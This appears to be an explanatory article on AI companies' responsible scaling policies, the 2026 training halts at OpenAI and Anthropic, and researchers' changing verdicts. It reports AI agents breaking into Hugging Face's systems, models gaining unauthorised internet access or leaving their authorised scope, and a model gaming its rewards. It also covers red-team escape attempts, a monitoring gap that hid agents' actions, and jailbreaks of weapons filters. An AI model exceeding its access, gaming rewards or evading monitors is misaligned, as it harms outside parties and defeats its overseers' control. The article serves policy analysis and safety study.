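In April 2026, Mowshowitz predicted that Anthropic would use its competitors' behaviour as an excuse to go forward almost regardless of the risk. He promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly".

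### The halts of 2026

Most of the halts came after AI models had gained access to outside computer systems or the open internet without permission. Several affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. The companies described four of the five halts. The Wall Street Journal reported the fifth, the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed that report in September.

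| Halt | Trigger | What stopped | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's work on Astra, August | OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold | Astra activities that fell short of new security controls | From 7 August, with work resuming piece by piece | Secured environments for each piece of work; OpenAI judged Astra fit for release on 1 September |
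| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | A security incident, together with the finding about Astra | Training of the latest models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | New security, monitoring and alignment requirements |
| Anthropic's riskier training environments, summer | Security incidents | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks, with some environments still closed on 31 August | A classifier that watches for attempts to escape |
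| OpenAI's most capable models, September | A research model gained limited internet access | Reinforcement learning and internal use | 11 days, to 1 October | Repairs after OpenAI attacked its own defences |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | A public release planned for October | No new date reported | Nothing reported |

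### Astra and the Critical threshold

OpenAI's August pause in work on Astra comes closest to what METR had in mind. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a goal. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It paused the Astra activities that did not yet meet its stricter controls.

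Fortune (2026) reported that the framework committed OpenAI to pausing model development at this threshold, while Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the requirement as slowing development until the safeguards were ready. OpenAI's conduct fits Axios' description. In mid-August OpenAI was doing some training and evaluation of Astra under the new controls, though Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that a significant number of workloads were still waiting.

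On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. So it formally declared the threshold crossed only when it was ready to release the model, but it had acted on the possibility for more than three weeks. This counts somewhat against Karnofsky's worry that a company will avoid admitting it has reached a threshold if the consequences are severe. OpenAI published its doubt within a day, but it also decided for itself how much work to stop and when the safeguards were good enough, so it could expect the consequences to be bearable.

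The burden on OpenAI is hard to measure. OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that its expanded monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power the monitored models use. But according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, the company had set no launch date for Astra, so nobody outside can say how late the model was. The article also linked the halt to the pledge Anthropic had withdrawn in February.

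Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework while still applying it. The company promised to take a broader approach and involve outside organisations. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, it had dissolved the preparedness team in July and called this streamlining ahead of a possible stock market listing. The broader approach may be stricter, but the rewrite may also remove the wording that made this the only framework to have visibly slowed a company.

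### The halts that followed incidents

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes OpenAI's two-week pause in reinforcement learning to both the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, and the evidence about Astra. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But right after that incident, before it had any finding about Astra, it stopped running its leading models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It would probably have halted some training even without a written threshold. It also described its new requirements as going beyond its existing framework, which suggests that the framework alone would have required less.

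One of those requirements resembles a small-scale if-then commitment. When OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, they are expected to pause the activity. The default is therefore to stop when the evidence is unclear, as Soares had wanted. The rule covers single training runs and tests, which a company can stop far more easily than the development of a model.

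OpenAI's September halt was broader than the August ones, and no capability threshold triggered it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed before restarting. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which is a lower standard than finding no route at all. METR and Redwood Research, which had carried out a pilot review earlier in the year, reported several further weaknesses on 22 October. One would have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had patched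 all the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, attributed the company's own halt to the incidents and did not cite any threshold in its responsible scaling policy. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its August Risk Report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) presented this as a sign that OpenAI and Anthropic were diverging. Anthropic had probably already closed some training environments by then. The halt is compatible with the earlier statement, because Anthropic had stopped parts of its training and not the models themselves. But Hubinger had reason to wonder whether Anthropic would announce a pause, since the public learned of the halt only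 when most of it was over.

The company had also stopped work for safety reasons before the summer. In February it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. In April it froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month because it was producing them faster than it could check them. It flagged more than a tenth of the environments in use for problems. That spring it also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features.

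These were real sacrifices. The April freeze met the minimum length set by Habryka's prediction market, but Anthropic froze changes to its training environments without giving up scaling, and the 2023 security commitments played no part in the freeze. The episode supports an Anthropic employee's argument that a company which pauses will do so because it would have wanted to even without a policy.

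OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly because of how the model behaved, whereas the company's Critical cyber threshold describes what a model can do. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the previous Astra model its most aligned to date. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may have been the right decision, and it may have cost a good deal of revenue, but no published threshold is known to have required it.

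### How safety researchers judged the halts

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called OpenAI's August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for handling safety concerns in the future. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, thought the company was making a legitimate effort and that more of its researchers would have left without the pause. In his account, the pressure on the company came from its staff, not from the policy. He expected the length and strength of such efforts to depend on the market and on how hard it is for a company to verify alignment internally.

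Mowshowitz was also fairly positive. He pointed out that neither company had stopped entirely, but thought both had substantially paused the parts of their work they could not trust. Anthropic's pause seemed smaller to him than OpenAI's. He also observed that a company finds it hard to slow down alone even when doing so serves its commercial interests, though much harder when it is a sacrifice. The halts of 2026 were mostly of the easier kind, because a company whose agents attack other people's computers has commercial reasons to fix the problem. They are therefore weak evidence of whether a company would stop when only the public stood to gain. Anthropic's halt was also too short and too narrow to oblige Mowshowitz to keep his promise.

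In a comment on a short story about Anthropic pausing, AI safety researcher Thomas Kwa imagined a costlier pause. In his version, the company's best model is close to being able to cause a catastrophe by itself, has dangerous goals, and defeats the company's controls. Anthropic is two months ahead of its competitors, so its current policy requires it to delay. The delay takes perhaps $2 billion a day off its market value, or roughly $120 billion if it uses up the whole lead. Staff try the cheapest fixes first. After three weeks, 40% of the company is working on the crisis, and when the lead is down to a month, everyone is eager to release a version that might be safe.

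At that point the policy no longer helps much, because Anthropic may resume once it has lost its lead. Kwa imagines that the chief executive decides to pause indefinitely anyway and takes the evidence to Congress and the United Nations. Another participant found this more plausible than the original story but still surprisingly optimistic. Reading the story had made a unilateral pause seem implausible to them, and they concluded that people who want one need a more specific plan than persuading companies to care about safety until they stop.

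### The letter and Amodei's essay

By August, AI companies had begun to talk about "pacing", while campaigners talked about pausing. Employees of the leading developers signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, as did some of Anthropic's senior leaders, according to the company. Axios called "pacing" the more anodyne term. Toner defended it, arguing that it means companies give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period. This is close to a conditional pause, except that nobody has to write down the standards beforehand.

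Anthropic distinguishes pacing within one company, which means putting safety ahead of speed when the two conflict, from pacing across the industry, which means an arrangement that keeps companies from racing each other to lower standards. It described its summer measures as examples of pacing within a company. It took the letter as a call for an industry-wide arrangement, and it wants a lawful and verifiable one as soon as possible. Mowshowitz called both the distinction and the company's position excellent. The distinction also fits the argument for version 3.0, since it leaves each company to decide its own speed and reserves binding rules for industry-wide arrangements.

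Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. The news agency ANI summarised its three steps as placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the industry's pace of progress, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for other companies, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Anthropic's agreement with METR came the next month. An evaluator inside Anthropic in August could have known about the closed training environments weeks before the public did, but such access alone would not have obliged the company to close them.

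## Who changed their verdict, who did not, and why

Several people who judged RSPs in the autumn of 2023 have since judged them again. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), was one of the most recent to do so, in his 30 November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The table uses only what people wrote or said themselves. It includes Williams and Freund, who changed their minds about version 3.0 within weeks of its release.

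| Person or group | First verdict | Later verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky | Autumn 2023: a compromise that people with very different fears could support | February 2026: useful for setting goals and reporting risk, harmful as a promise to pause | Costly thresholds distorted Anthropic's assessments |
| Evan Hubinger | October 2023: "pauses done right" | Early 2026: the original case deserves less weight | Regulation to back the policies looked very unlikely |
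| Ryan Greenblatt | Autumn 2023: good policies might cut the risk about fivefold | May 2025: last-minute loosening defeats much of a policy's value | Anthropic weakened a security standard days before applying it |
| Dario Amodei | November 2023: a prototype for regulation | November 2026: pausing is undesirable, but the law should limit the pace | AI is advancing faster |
| Williams and Freund | Early 2026, on version 3.0: "rather negative" | March 2026, on version 3.0: more positive | Risk Reports and the Roadmap partly make up for the lost pledge |
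| Oliver Habryka | Autumn 2023: the policy would quiet people pressing for a slowdown | Early 2026: if-then commitments "are dead" | No reliable tests, and nobody bound by them |
| Simeon Campos and SaferAI | Autumn 2023: risk management done wrong | 2025: median score of about 18% for twelve policies | No company had said how much risk it would accept |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | December 2023: the makings of a deployment policy, nothing more | December 2026: the reports are valuable, the standard "woefully inadequate" | Anthropic disclosed more than he expected and promised less |

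The supporters have changed their verdicts more than the critics have. Karnofsky and Hubinger work at the same company and defend the same rewrite, but they give different reasons.

### Karnofsky's new purpose for the policies

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky says that his main goals have changed little since 2023, and that a voluntary pause was never one of them. But he has changed his mind about how the policies achieve those goals. He used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies, and the text to improve their behaviour. He now expects sincere employees at some companies to do good work in the spirit of a policy, and other companies to match whatever the public can see of that work.

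His hopes for regulation have changed in a similar way. He once thought that if companies agreed on what an ambitious safety regime would look like, governments would be more likely to create one. He now puts more weight on companies adopting measures that don't slow them down, which governments could then require. He wants the most risk reduction "per unit of business pain".

Karnofsky's best evidence that a policy can work without a pause is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's restrictions. He believes the company would not have built such strong defences against people seeking help with weapons without something very like the RSP. Researchers prioritised the classifiers that block these requests largely because of the policy. Many departments then had to build the classifiers into products, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked,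 and make sure that partners offering Claude ran them too. The policy gave all these people a publicly announced goal. Karnofsky is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

Habryka disputed even this success. He thought anyone could jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours of work, a trivial delay for someone building a biological weapon. Drake Thomas replied that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which Anthropic's protections did not cover at the time. One of the researchers behind the example agreed, but added that the team had later also bypassed the biological filters with about 40 hours of work, and that the flaw had since been fixed. Habryka conceded that he might be wrong. Forty hours is still short compared with the time a weapon would take to build, but someone who has to send many suspicious prompts is easier to catch. The policy seems to have produced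 a real safeguard, though its strength is uncertain.

Readers also questioned Karnofsky's claim that he had been consistent. One pointed out that he had written a report on if-then commitments, whose standard formula included delaying a model "if needed". Karnofsky replied by quoting his earlier writing. In 2023 he had argued that agreement about conditional pausing would make it easier to get well-enforced regulation. In the report, he had warned that careful companies might keep such commitments while careless ones rushed ahead, and had suggested an escape clause for that case.

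His earlier writing supports him on this point, since he expected pauses to come mainly through government. But he had also written that it would be "extremely valuable" to establish a wide consensus that pausing under certain conditions would be good. Anthropic's pledge was the best-known example of a company accepting that principle, and he led the work that removed the pledge.

### The defenders who had counted on regulation

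Karnofsky attributes the rewrite mainly to design flaws, not to poor prospects for regulation, which he had known about for some time. In his account, RSPs appeared when hopes for strict regulation were near their highest. The prominent researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton had begun to warn publicly about catastrophic risks a few months earlier, and the British summit and an American executive order were about to follow. Anyone who expected that progress to continue would have predicted a very different situation in 2026.

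Hubinger's main reason is regulation. He wrote that the case for RSPs had depended heavily on their becoming law, that this was now "extremely unlikely", and that version 3.0 therefore relies on transparency. He said he had always been clear about this dependence, and his October 2023 post confirms it. But his forecast that Anthropic's security commitments might make it pause did not depend on any government. Regulation also did not fail completely, though no law yet sets firm conditions for stopping.

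Sam Bowman, who also blamed the political environment, thought the new commitments still had "some heft" because outsiders can verify more of what Anthropic does. Hubinger and Bowman both work for Anthropic, and blaming politics is more comfortable for its staff than blaming the company.

In the discussion under Karnofsky's post, another supporter conceded more plainly, telling Habryka that his perspective on RSPs had "aged better than mine". They planned to write about how they had been wrong and why, though they still disagreed with significant parts of Habryka's argument.

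Greenblatt's doubts have a more specific source, the security revision of May 2025. It tested his expectations that written policies would be hard to loosen and that insiders, METR and the Long-Term Benefit Trust would hold Anthropic to account.

Christiano supported RSPs in 2023 on the condition that they not make regulation harder. Laws have since borrowed from the frameworks, which suggests that the frameworks helped regulation, although Ó hÉigeartaigh and Thomas disagree about whether Anthropic's policy worked against stricter rules.

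### A quick change of mind at GovAI

Williams and Freund changed their minds and gave version 3.0 conditional approval after studying it more closely. They had worried most about the loss of the pledge to pause, even though they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They wrote that whether the rewrite does more good than harm depends on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

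Anthropic has since done fairly well on the first condition, given how much it admitted in its August Risk Report. The second is harder to judge, partly because OpenAI began rewriting its framework in August.

### Critics who say they were right

After version 3.0 came out, Habryka wrote: "If-then commitments are dead. There are no ifs, there are also no thens." He meant that nobody had tests clear enough to trigger a halt, and that no company or country had bound itself to act on them. He wanted people to work instead on laws that slow AI development immediately, for example by making developers liable for harm, stopping data centre construction or taxing AI chips. He pointed out that SB 1047, the failed Californian bill, would have created direct liability, and that Senator Bernie Sanders and others in Congress had called for a halt to data centre construction, though often for environmental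 reasons he thought confused.

Karnofsky replied that he had seen roughly no momentum for slowing AI immediately, and more for rules based on tests and if-then commitments. What happened to the bills supports Karnofsky's view, because SB 1047 failed while SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which are built around company frameworks, became law. But neither law has an if-then rule that requires a company to stop, and the European code leaves the decision to stop to the company.

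Habryka published his 2023 predictions, so they are easy to check. He had called one of Anthropic's promises an IOU, and Anthropic never fully kept it. He had also said Anthropic could meet its security commitments without pausing, and it did so after narrowing one of them.

His fear that the policy would quiet people pressing for a slowdown has held up less well. Nolan's *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026) describes "mounting criticism" from the AI safety community, which the company once counted as its closest ally. Version 3.0 is now one of many complaints. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list by Nathan Calvin that includes the abandoned pledge, Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power, and its heavy spending on automating AI research. The policy may have kept critics quiet for its first two years, but nobody has measured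 that.

Habryka was also less certain in 2023 than his later "I told you so" might suggest. He had roughly accepted Greenblatt's 60% chance that the ASL-4 tests and safeguards would appear in time. That forecast was never tested, because ASL-3 protections arrived sooner than it assumed. The "I told you so" referred to his prediction about state-backed hackers, which he says he made online and at many events. He named Greenblatt as someone who could confirm how often he had complained.

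Campos's criticism is the easiest to verify. The stated level of acceptable risk that he found missing in 2023 was still missing from all twelve policies two years later, and from version 3.0. He described the documents correctly, but that does not show that a numerical limit would have worked, given how little anyone knows about the probabilities involved.

Mowshowitz thought people who had predicted broken commitments deserved credit and those who had trusted the policy should adjust their views. His own record is mixed. He had expected Anthropic to explain away an inconvenient alarm, but the company instead removed the consequence the alarm was meant to trigger. He has also admitted misjudging the Risk Reports.

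In his post of 2 December 2026, Mowshowitz supports independent audits of such reports because they often reveal things that are embarrassing for the companies, alarming or both. But he doubts that any law could specify a report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game. He also thinks the promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees no longer fully holds, since the companies let evaluators in but also have intellectual property to keep secret.

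Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the strongest claim to foresight. He wrote that he would probably feel betrayed if he had ever had the "faintest, tiniest credence" in the policy, and asked people to remember that he had been right to call it empty. He did not say when he had made that judgement. MIRI's published assessment from October 2023, by Soares, was harsh, but it called writing down conditions for a pause a good first step, so it did not judge the policy empty. "Empty" describes the pledge to pause better than it describes the rest of the policy, which led to the jailbreak defences.

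Yudkowsky asked people to count only outcomes and ignore promises that nobody has yet had to keep. This rule denies companies credit for good intentions, but it also means critics have to count the promises a company kept at some expense, such as by running classifiers that sometimes block paying customers.

Ruben Bloom, another critic, wrote that Anthropic employees told him in 2022 to worry less because the company would not push the frontier of AI. After that assurance failed, he wrote, they pointed to the RSP, and now its pledge was gone too. The first assurance was mostly private and its wording is disputed, but the RSP's pledge was published. Together they are a stronger reason to distrust Anthropic's next promise than either is alone.

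### How much of the field went into evaluations and commitments

Habryka's largest complaint is that the choice to pursue conditional commitments had more effect than any other decision on where people in AI safety worked. In his view, it made METR and Apollo Research, another organisation that tests AI models, the most popular and prestigious places to go. When a reader said that this overstated the effort, Habryka estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved to plans of that kind.

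The reader had pointed to other work, such as Redwood Research's, and thought that METR and Apollo had substantially changed direction at least a year earlier. Karnofsky objected that testing for dangerous abilities was older than the idea of if-then commitments, had attracted more resources at nearly every point, and was useful for other reasons. He doubted that most people in AI safety had worked on either. Habryka answered from memory that the case for RSPs had seemed central each time he talked to people who were thinking of joining METR and Apollo, and each time he assessed the two organisations for grants.

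Habryka then extended the claim to Anthropic, where he thought almost half of all AI safety talent worked. He believed most of the company's safety work in 2024 and 2025 had revolved around the RSP. Karnofsky said this didn't sound "remotely right", since a lot of the work organised under the policy would have made sense without it. Habryka conceded he had overstated the share and put it at 15–20% of the work at Anthropic.

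That revision lowers the total considerably. If half the field works at Anthropic and spends 15–20% of its effort on the policy, that is 7.5–10% of the field's effort. Even if Habryka's 60% holds for everyone else, which adds 30%, the total is about 40%. On his own figures, then, conditional commitments took up a large minority of the field's effort, not most of it. All of these numbers are impressions, and funding may have been divided differently.

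The only attempt at a count concerned METR's staff. Beth Barnes of METR said only two or three of its current employees had held full-time jobs in technical AI safety before joining. A critic listed fourteen who had been around the field for years and would probably be working on a related project if METR did not exist, including Barnes. Barnes went through the names and said most had been students, grantmakers or people in non-technical jobs. She accepted two as clear cases, thought a few others debatable and added one the critic had missed. For comparison, she named thirty people at Anthropic who had worked on technical safety elsewhere.

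Barnes counted people who had left technical safety jobs, while the critic counted everyone who might otherwise have done something useful for AI safety. Habryka preferred the broader count because he considers technical safety work less valuable at the margin than organising and communicating. He agreed that METR had taken fewer people than Anthropic or OpenAI. So if the field's talent went to the wrong place, most of it probably went to the companies.

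This doesn't show what the same people would have achieved otherwise. Habryka thinks they should have been explaining the risk of extinction directly to policymakers. One campaigner agreed, and wanted the money for evaluations to go to public awareness and lobbying instead. Karnofsky has long favoured raising awareness, but thinks attempts to slow AI have gained little traction.

### METR's course

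METR promoted RSPs in 2023, but Barnes left them out when she described its purpose in early 2026. She said that METR exists to keep an AI catastrophe from taking the world by surprise. It tries to continually assess how dangerous current and near-future systems are, and she said it should be "boring and neutral and straightforward". She hoped METR would find problems that companies had missed, ensure that people learned from early accidents, and help governments respond well if they became more willing to act.

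Barnes thinks these aims have been fairly constant, but she said her memory is not great and she would not be very surprised to learn she had once emphasised conditional commitments more. METR's 2023 post on RSPs suggests the organisation did emphasise them more then, though testing was always its main work.

METR's work in 2026 fits Barnes's description. It reviewed Anthropic's Risk Reports, investigated the break-in at Hugging Face, and published its finding that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress. Habryka still could not see exactly how METR's measurements would make the world safer, although he generally thinks it is good to help people understand what is happening. Mowshowitz expects the world to be surprised anyway. METR has at least kept a role that does not depend on companies honouring their policies, though it still needs them to give evaluators access.

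### The delay of November 2026

Amodei's new essay bears on several of these verdicts. He proposes that American law require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and evaluators inside the companies. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and govern the pace of the most advanced development. His proposal partly weakens Hubinger's reason for giving up on the original case, because the head of Hubinger's own company is now asking for the kind of rules Hubinger thought extremely unlikely, although Congress has not passed them.

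According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models and moved the early training of its next model from November to January. It will use the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety work and set up computing systems that better protect its model weights. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on future ones. Amodei described the delay as a precaution, not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic's declaration to investors about its AI research threshold did not oblige it to delay.

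Karnofsky wrote in February that he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a responsible scaling policy, and Anthropic's delay does not contradict him. Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost. Amodei calls the delays "costly", but six weeks is short, and Nolan reports that the company's shares jumped on the news.

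Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He cites the danger that authoritarian states would get there first, the benefits of AI, and his belief that companies can build it safely. He adds that if Anthropic came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". This conditional pause has no test or threshold, and nobody outside the company judges whether its condition has been met. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out that it could not. Habryka had said that the condition was always the leaders' own judgement, and Amodei has now stated this openly.
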